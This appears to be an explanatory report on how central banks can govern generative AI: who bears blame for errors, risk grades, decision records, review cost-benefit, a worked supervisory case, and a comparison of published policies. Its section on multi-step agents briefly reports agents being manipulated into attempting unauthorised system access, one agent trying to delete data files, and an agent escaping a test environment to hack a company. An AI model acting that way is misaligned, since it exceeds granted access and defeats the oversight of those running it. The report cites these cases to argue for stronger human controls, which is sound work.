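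At a central bank, the reviewing official is the person most likely to be blamed for errors she had little control over. If she had one hour for twenty files, her signature proves that she handled the paper, but the managers who set her workload had more control over whether anyone opened the log. Green's concern that oversight rules shift blame to staff applies here.

South Africa's government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 sources did not exist. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, admitted that his department had failed to spot them before publication, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). He also promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, as Maruccia (2026) reports in *A government used AI to write its AI regulations*. Holding them responsible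 may be fair, since it takes a minute to look up a source, but it would be less fair if their managers had encouraged them to use AI and left no time for checking.

### The Deloitte refund

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its welfare penalties. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's report contained errors, and the department later released letters that show how each side dealt with them.

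On 22 August 2025, a journalist passed an academic's concerns to the department, which asked Deloitte for an answer the same day. The report attributed two works to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. It also cited a real article about the conditions attached to welfare payments under the wrong title, and used it to support a point about software design.

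The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. It told the finance department that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it this. It demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587, which depended on the report being of professional quality. Fortune (2025) reports that the revised version disclosed the use of AI and no longer contained invented quotations from a federal judge.

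Deloitte repaid about 22% of the contract's value. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* puts the refund at $290,000, but that is probably the value of the whole contract in US dollars.

The supplier therefore bore a financial cost, but the department still had to answer questions about a report it had accepted. Nobody blames an individual analyst in the released letters. Deloitte insisted that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but the department had paid for independent assurance and had written to Deloitte that the errors could undermine the credibility of the analysis.

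If a central bank had based the €40 million order on a report like this, refunding the consultant's fee would cover only a tiny part of the supervised bank's loss. The central bank would also have to explain why an outsider found the errors before its own staff did.

iAfrica lists similar incidents at other public bodies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, for example, published a report in which 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. No central bank is on the list, but this is weak evidence that central banks check better, since outsiders never see many of their documents.

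### If the AI is more accurate

If AI made far fewer mistakes than people, the need for careful checking would be a weaker reason to have humans make the final decisions. According to an article published by the IMF (2026), judgment, empathy and responsibility "cannot be automated", but someone who cares mainly about results will want to know why that matters.

One reason to keep final decisions human is legal. When a law gives a committee the power to set interest rates, its members have to exercise that power themselves. If they automatically adopted every AI recommendation, they would leave the choice to a system that parliament never authorised. Parliament can also question a governor, reject a poor explanation and refuse to reappoint them. A model can generate an explanation, but it has no job or reputation to lose if the explanation is bad. A bank facing an order should also be able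 to make its case to someone with the power to reconsider it.

The strongest reply is that citizens may care more about stable prices and jobs than about who sets the interest rate. Legislatures followed similar reasoning when they took rate decisions away from elected politicians, partly because evidence suggested that independent central banks would control inflation better. If voters accepted less control in return for better results once, they might do so again. If AI could prevent a recession that a committee would have caused, keeping the decision human would put people out of work.

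But legislatures chose central bank independence openly. They set the goal and kept the right to question the people in charge. A central bank that quietly let AI decide would make that choice for the public. The reply is therefore an argument for asking the legislature to change the law, which voters could reasonably support if the evidence were good enough.

That evidence would take a long time to collect for interest rate decisions. Suppose a committee makes the right decision 70% of the time and an AI system 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A standard statistical test would need about 290 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At eight meetings a year, collecting them would take about 36 years, even if economists could agree afterwards on which decisions were right.

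Accuracy is much easier to establish for factual findings. A central bank could evaluate a tool on several hundred old inspection files within months. If the tool counted failed tests more reliably than the inspectors, making them recount every test by hand would be hard to defend. An official would still have to adopt the finding and answer for it, but she could cite the evaluation as a good reason to trust the count.

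## Decision rules for central banks, and how published policies compare

An official facing a deadline can't work out from scratch how much checking a draft needs and who may approve it. A central bank can settle both in advance by grading its uses of AI and setting duties for each grade.

### Three grades of use

The grade for each use of generative AI depends on what an error would cause, whether the central bank could undo it, and how far anyone can check the output. The grade is low if an error would only waste staff time, medium if it would mislead colleagues in their own work, and high if it could change a final decision or reach the public in the central bank's name.

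A use moves up a grade if its errors are hard to undo. An economist can correct a wrong figure in a research note the next day. But if a model drops 35 of 40 reported risks from a committee's list, nobody will know what to put back, so sorting risks for a committee belongs in the high grade.

Output that nobody can check against an independent source may still help staff decide what to investigate. For example, a model might flag a bank because its liquidity reports resemble those of banks that later failed. An inspector can follow up on the flag, but she shouldn't cite it as evidence in a medium- or high-grade paper.

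| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Tidying meeting notes, drafting internal emails, finding documents | Research summaries, computer code, internal charts | Supervisory findings, legal opinions, rate briefings, published text |
| Required check | The user reads the output before sending it | The user checks the main claims against their sources | Competent staff check every material finding and search for omissions, and someone who didn't draft the paper reviews it |
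| Who may approve | The user | The user's manager | The person or body with legal authority, after the named checkers have signed |
| Record | None | Tool, date and sources checked | Full decision record |
| Work stops when | Confidential data enters an unapproved tool | A main claim has no source | A material finding has no source, a citation is false, a checker lacks time, or the model has changed since its last test |

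The grade depends on how the output is used, so it can change when the output is reused elsewhere. An economist's AI-assisted summary is medium-grade while it helps her plan her research, but becomes high-grade when she pastes a paragraph of it into the rate committee's briefing. Using AI to correct grammar is low-grade in an email but high-grade in the text of an order.

AI may not cast a vote, sign a measure or issue one under any grade. It also may not invent reasons for a decision after officials have made it.

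Staff will be tempted to grade work as medium when it should be high, to avoid the extra checks, so someone outside the drafting team should regrade a sample of papers every few months.

The stop rules matter most under time pressure. The BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), written by a task force from seven central banks in the Americas, lists publishing AI-generated documents without proper review "due to urgency" as an example of a practice that a central bank could prohibit. A supervisor may have to act on a Sunday night because a bank will run out of cash on Monday. In that case staff should remove the unchecked AI findings from the paper and let the board decide based on the rest, because a gap the board knows about is less dangerous than a false finding it believes.

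### The decision record

For high-grade work, the decision record shows what AI contributed, who checked it, what they changed and who decided.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | What the central bank will commit to, under which legal power, and who decides |
| Grade | The grade, one sentence of reasons, and the name of the person who set it |
| Tool | Product, model version and date of each run |
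| Question and inputs | The exact wording of the question and the documents the model received |
| AI contribution | The original output, marked to show what remains in the final paper |
| Material findings | One line for each, with the page, paragraph or table row that supports it |
| Checks | Who opened which source, when, and how they searched for omissions |
| Changes | What reviewers corrected or rejected, and why |
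| Open doubts | Anything that staff could not confirm, and any dissent |
| Alternatives | Serious options that staff or the model discarded |
| Reasons and adoption | The decision-makers' own reasons, with the date and the signatures or votes |
| Later errors | Faults that came to light afterwards, and every document that relies on them |

Software can fill in the tool, the date and the inputs. The list of material findings takes the most work, but it makes the checks much faster because the reviewer knows which page to open. The reviewer can also see from the exact question put to the tool whether the analyst hinted at the answer she wanted.

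Entries under "Checks" should be specific enough for an auditor to test, such as "I read paragraphs 40 to 71 of the judgment." "Reviewed by legal" is too vague because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular claim. A lawyer will probably also be more careful before signing a specific statement.

Staff might leave their doubts out of a detailed record to avoid embarrassment later, because courts or parliamentary committees may ask to see it. Managers can reduce this problem by treating a recorded doubt as good work, even when the board goes ahead anyway.

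### When extra review pays

The grades set a minimum. To decide whether to go further, a central bank can compare the cost of a review with the loss it would prevent. Review pays when

C < p × d × L

where C is the cost of the review, p the chance that the draft contains a serious error, d the chance that the review catches it, and L the loss if the error gets through. With a 5% chance of error, a 70% chance of catching it and a loss of €200,000, the review is worth up to 5% × 70% × €200,000 = €7,000. At €100 an hour, that buys 70 hours.

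A second review is worth less because the first has already removed most of the errors. The chance that an error remains is 5% × 30% = 1.5%, so an equally good and independent second review is worth 1.5% × 70% × €200,000 = €2,100. If the second reviewer relies on the same AI summary as the first and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the review is worth 1.5% × 20% × €200,000 = €600.

The chance of error is usually a guess, and at 1% the first review would be worth only €1,400. It can be easier to calculate how high the chance of error must be to justify the review. A review that costs €1,500 is worthwhile if the chance of error exceeds 1,500 / (0.7 × 200,000), or about 1.1%. By the 3/n rule, the central bank would need about 280 error-free test papers to show that the true figure is lower. Few departments will have that many, so the review is a sensible precaution.

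Reviewers also cause some losses. If they wrongly change 2% of sound drafts, at a cost of €20,000 each time, the average loss per draft is 95% × 2% × €20,000 = €380. This reduces the value of the first review from €7,000 to €6,620.

L should include outsiders' losses, because the test can go badly wrong if the central bank counts only its own. For example, an unjustified €40 million order might cost the central bank €200,000 in legal fees, while the supervised bank pays for the building.

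Even then, the formula leaves out legality and public trust. No court would excuse an unexamined order on the grounds that checking it was poor value for money. An invented quotation in a statement on interest rates may cause no measurable loss but still make people slower to believe the next statement. The cost test can therefore justify adding to the checks the grade requires, but never reducing them.

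### An order from draft to signature

In this invented case, the supervisors of the bank with the weak data centre are considering the €40 million order for a second data centre. A language model drafts the legal and financial assessment, and the draft contains one planted error, a citation to a source that does not support the claim.

The supervisor in charge of the file grades the work high, because the assessment could change a binding measure and the bank can't easily recover its money once it has built the data centre. Staff can check every part of the assessment against test logs, accounts or judgments, so the rules allow AI to draft it. In the decision record, the supervisor enters the question she gave the model: "Does the evidence support an order, a milder measure or no action?" Before anyone reads the draft, an inspector writes down his own rating of the weakness, following one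 of the better-tested review designs.

The draft runs to 12 pages and cites nine judgments. The supervisor finds six material findings in it:

- Seven of the ten recovery tests failed.
- The failed tests took longer than four hours.
- The bank has known about the fault for two years.
- The bank can afford the second data centre.
- The law allows the supervisor to order structural repairs.
- The supervisor does not have to try a milder measure first.

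The inspector compares the first three with the test logs and the bank's letters, and all three are correct.

A financial analyst checks the fourth finding. According to the draft, the order would lower the bank's capital ratio from 14.0% to 13.5%, still well above its requirement of 11%. The bank's latest regulatory return shows €1,120 million of capital and €8,000 million of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are). Subtracting the €40 million cost from the capital gives 1,080 / 8,000 = 13.5%, so the arithmetic is right. But the model treated the whole cost as an immediate loss, whereas the bank would spread it over the life of the building, so the real effect would be smaller. She keeps the finding and adds a sentence explaining the assumption.

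The lawyer confirms the legal power to order repairs and turns to the last finding. The draft quotes paragraph 58 of a judgment: "The supervisor may order structural repairs without first imposing a milder measure." A program confirms that the judgment exists and the quotation is exact. She then reads the whole judgment, as she would for any material citation. Paragraph 57 limits the ruling to banks that have already failed to carry out a milder measure, and this bank has never received one.

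Work stops, and the supervisor takes the paper off Thursday's agenda. The lawyer rechecks the other eight citations, which are all sound. She also searches, without using the draft, for judgments on milder measures. A colleague looks for other papers that rely on paragraph 58, finds one about a different bank and puts it on hold. The record now shows the error, who found it and how the lawyer reads the judgment.

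The revised paper has two full options. The bank could build the second data centre, or rent backup capacity for €6 million and repeat the tests within six months. A second lawyer who has not worked on the file reads the judgment and signs. The bank receives the draft for comment and confirms that it could rent the capacity by March.

The board members get the paper with a cover page that lists what AI drafted, who checked it and what changed. One member asks why the supervisor shouldn't order the second data centre anyway. The inspector answers that rented capacity would fix the same fault if the new tests succeed. The board chooses the cheaper measure, and the chair states its reasons for the record and signs the order.

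No board member read the judgment, and none needed to, because two named lawyers were responsible for it. The error caused a week's delay and perhaps ten hours of work.

### What central banks have published

Published policies contain some of these rules. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *AI Transparency Statement* summarises its internal policy for the public. The BIS report is advice that no central bank has to follow. The Federal Reserve Board wrote its compliance plan because a White House memorandum required one. The European Central Bank's principles come from a speech by Pedro Machado, a member of its Supervisory Board, as reported in *AI Principles* by the newsletter ECB Watch.

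| | What it requires or recommends | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of Australia | Staff use approved tools, review output for accuracy before use, disclose AI's influence and keep documentation | Who reviews, against which source, and what happens if there is no time |
| BIS | Human experts review all AI results as drafts, and staff label work that used generative AI | How the experts should check, and what they should record |
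| Federal Reserve Board | Users report their use cases, and the chief AI officer approves any high-impact use | How anyone checks a single memo or finding |
| ECB Watch on the ECB | The ECB assesses the risks of every tool it develops or deploys and bases results on checkable sources | Who checks the sources for a particular decision |

The Reserve Bank of Australia's statement is unusually open about where the bank uses AI. It lists "policy and legal" among the domains of use, and describes this use as analysis supporting staff who advise decision-makers. The bank also commits to human review wherever AI could significantly affect the public, but it doesn't define a significant effect, and an internal analysis may not affect the public until a board acts on it. The bank's duty to review AI output for accuracy is broader and more useful.

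However, its definition of AI leaves one-off analytical work, such as ad hoc modelling not deployed for repeated use, outside the governance framework. The framework would not cover a model an economist built for a single board paper, even though that paper might lead to a rate decision. Grading the use instead of the system would close this gap, and the central bank's internal guidelines may already do so.

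Australia's banking supervisor, APRA, is more cautious. In a statement last updated in February 2026, it limits its use of AI to internal efficiency and does not list policy or legal analysis as a use. It also says that AI is not involved in supervisory decisions "without human intervention", which could mean anything from fully reviewing the output to clicking to approve it.

The ten actions in the BIS report mostly concern how to run an AI programme. They are to set up a committee, define principles, build a framework, keep an inventory of tools, map who uses them, assess risks, monitor, report incidents, train staff and update the framework. None of them requires anyone to open a source document. The report's separate list of controls for generative AI is closer to what a reviewer needs. It includes procedures for expert validation and warns that output can seem accurate when it isn't.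 But it also calls for using only "explicable" AI outcomes, which would rule out most language model output if staff took it literally.

The report also adapts the "three lines of defence", a standard way of dividing up responsibility for risk management. If this were applied to the graded rules, the analyst using the tool would check its output, a risk department would regrade samples, and internal auditors would test whether the decision records are true.

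The Federal Reserve Board switched to the term "super intelligence" in October 2026 because of Executive Order 14434, and the official in charge is now the Chief Super Intelligence Officer. The new name does not affect how anyone should check a draft. The approval rules described here come from the October 2025 plan.

Under that plan, the Federal Reserve Board is developing a framework that matches the level of approval to the level of risk, so that lower-level managers can approve more uses. Waivers from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI need a written justification and must be recertified each year. The Board can also detect and shut down AI use that breaks its policy. These are strong controls over which tools and uses the Board permits, but the required records describe how AI is used, not the decisions that relied on it.

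Machado's account shows that the ECB takes the risks seriously. According to ECB Watch, he named confident but wrong output, loss of skill, opaque reasoning and cyber attacks. He also described a risk that the other policies barely mention, that AI at the banks increasingly exchanges information with AI at the supervisor and staff never see the important part. If the bank in the example had used a model to write its response to the draft order, and the supervisor had used another to summarise it, either model could have left out the offer to rent capacity by March. The ECB's answer to opacity is to make AI systems show their reasoning clearly, which helps a reviewer find the source but can't replace it.

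Stop rules for individual papers are the weakest point in all these policies. The BIS report's ban on publishing without proper review comes closest.

### What supervisors ask of banks

Central banks and other supervisors are often more precise when they write for commercial banks. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, and take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028. Under the guidelines, an institution that can't bring the risks of an outside supplier's AI within acceptable limits should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service.

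Under the guidelines, basic policies are also enough for low-risk uses such as drafting emails or summarising internal meeting notes, while credit decisions need much stricter controls, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Institutions must keep an inventory that lists each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it. A central bank could copy most of this but would need some care with meeting notes, because a wrong summary of a rate-setting meeting could move markets.

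In November 2025, MAS proposed that institutions rate each use by its impact, complexity and reliance on AI (Mondaq, *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*). Central banks would find it useful to grade reliance too, because this helps them notice cases where a person has the final say but almost always follows the model. The proposal did not include reversibility as a factor.

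The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published 12 recommended practices on 15 October 2026. They are voluntary, and institutions can adapt them to their size and risks, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The June consultation draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), is more specific about human oversight than any of the central banks' own policies. According to the draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Firms should assess whether their overseers are effective, track when they override the AI, and investigate staff who always approve its recommendations.

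The draft also recommends performance measures that reward good oversight. A central bank that rewards the use of AI, as the US Reserve Banks do, would have to give at least equal weight to the errors its staff catch.

Supervisors sometimes ask no more of banks than of themselves. According to Enzai, a software vendor, the US guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April 2026 explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents. Other US rules still apply to banks that use these tools, but this guidance gives neither banks nor the Federal Reserve's own staff a standard for checking a language model's work.

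### Agents that act in several steps

An AI agent plans a task and carries out several steps by itself, such as searching files, running code and sending messages. Reviewing only the final result works badly because an early mistake affects everything that follows. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The agent may also have done something that no reviewer can undo.

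The central bank should therefore grade an agent by the most harmful action it can take, even if its task is modest. An agent that collects recovery-test logs is medium-grade if it can only read files. If it can also email the supervised bank to request missing logs, it is high-grade, because a message from a supervisor may make the bank's managers think an investigation has begun.

These precautions are reasonable even for software that works as intended. DIGIT reports that, in one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* mentions a more serious incident in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

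Central banks should start agents with read-only access to a fixed set of documents. A person should approve any step that sends anything outside the bank, changes an official record, spends money or removes evidence from consideration. Agents shouldn't be able to widen their own access. The Financial Stability Board recommended several of these limits in its June draft, along with individual identifiers for agents and a log of the tools and data they use at each step. Ordinary software should write that log, because an agent's own account of what it did is also AI output and may be wrong.

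Approval points need to be few. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day, an official who has 30 seconds for each request will spend an hour and forty minutes approving steps she has hardly read. The final FSB report calls for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, according to CNA. In the data-centre case, two approval points would probably be enough, one before the agent contacts the bank and one before it leaves any test log out of the analysis.

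The FSB also dropped a line from its draft that told firms to treat agents as "synthetic employees". This is a clear improvement, because an employee who receives a badly worded instruction will often ask what the manager meant, while an agent may follow it literally and produce a result nobody wanted. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning from the final report, that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A central bank should repeat its tests after either change, as it would after a model update.

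Rules for agents are still developing. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance. Singapore's SAFR framework already covers how firms authorise an agent's actions, when human oversight starts and what to record, but MAS has not committed to making it mandatory, according to Fintech News Singapore. Until central banks have more experience, they should keep agents out of any step that commits the institution.

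### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Checking every claim in an AI draft could use up most of the time that AI saves. For example, a paper with 60 factual claims might take an analyst 20 hours to write without AI. With AI, she might have a draft after four hours, but checking all 60 claims at 15 minutes each would take another 15 hours, so she would save one hour.

But the high grade requires checking only the material findings and looking for omissions, not checking every claim. If 12 claims are material and each takes half an hour to check, that takes six hours. Three more hours to look for omissions and two and a half to spot-check ten other claims bring the total to 15.5 hours, which saves the analyst four and a half. The independent reviewer's time makes little difference to the comparison because she would take about as long with a paper written by hand.

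That saving is useful but far smaller than the one the Reserve Bank software developer reported. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, which isn't possible with a supervisory finding.

Automation can shorten some of the checking. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests that firms look for ways to automate parts of their performance tests as they use AI for more tasks. For a legal opinion, software can do the mechanical citation checks, leaving the lawyer more time to read the judgments.

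For some papers, checking the AI draft will still take as much time as the AI saves, and staff should write those without it. Managers may prefer to keep the AI draft and shorten the check, because the hours saved show up immediately and a missed error may not surface for a year. A central bank can guard against this by logging drafting and checking time for a few dozen similar papers, half of them written with AI. If a department reports large time savings and hardly any checking time, the central bank should read some of the department's decision records before holding it up as an example.
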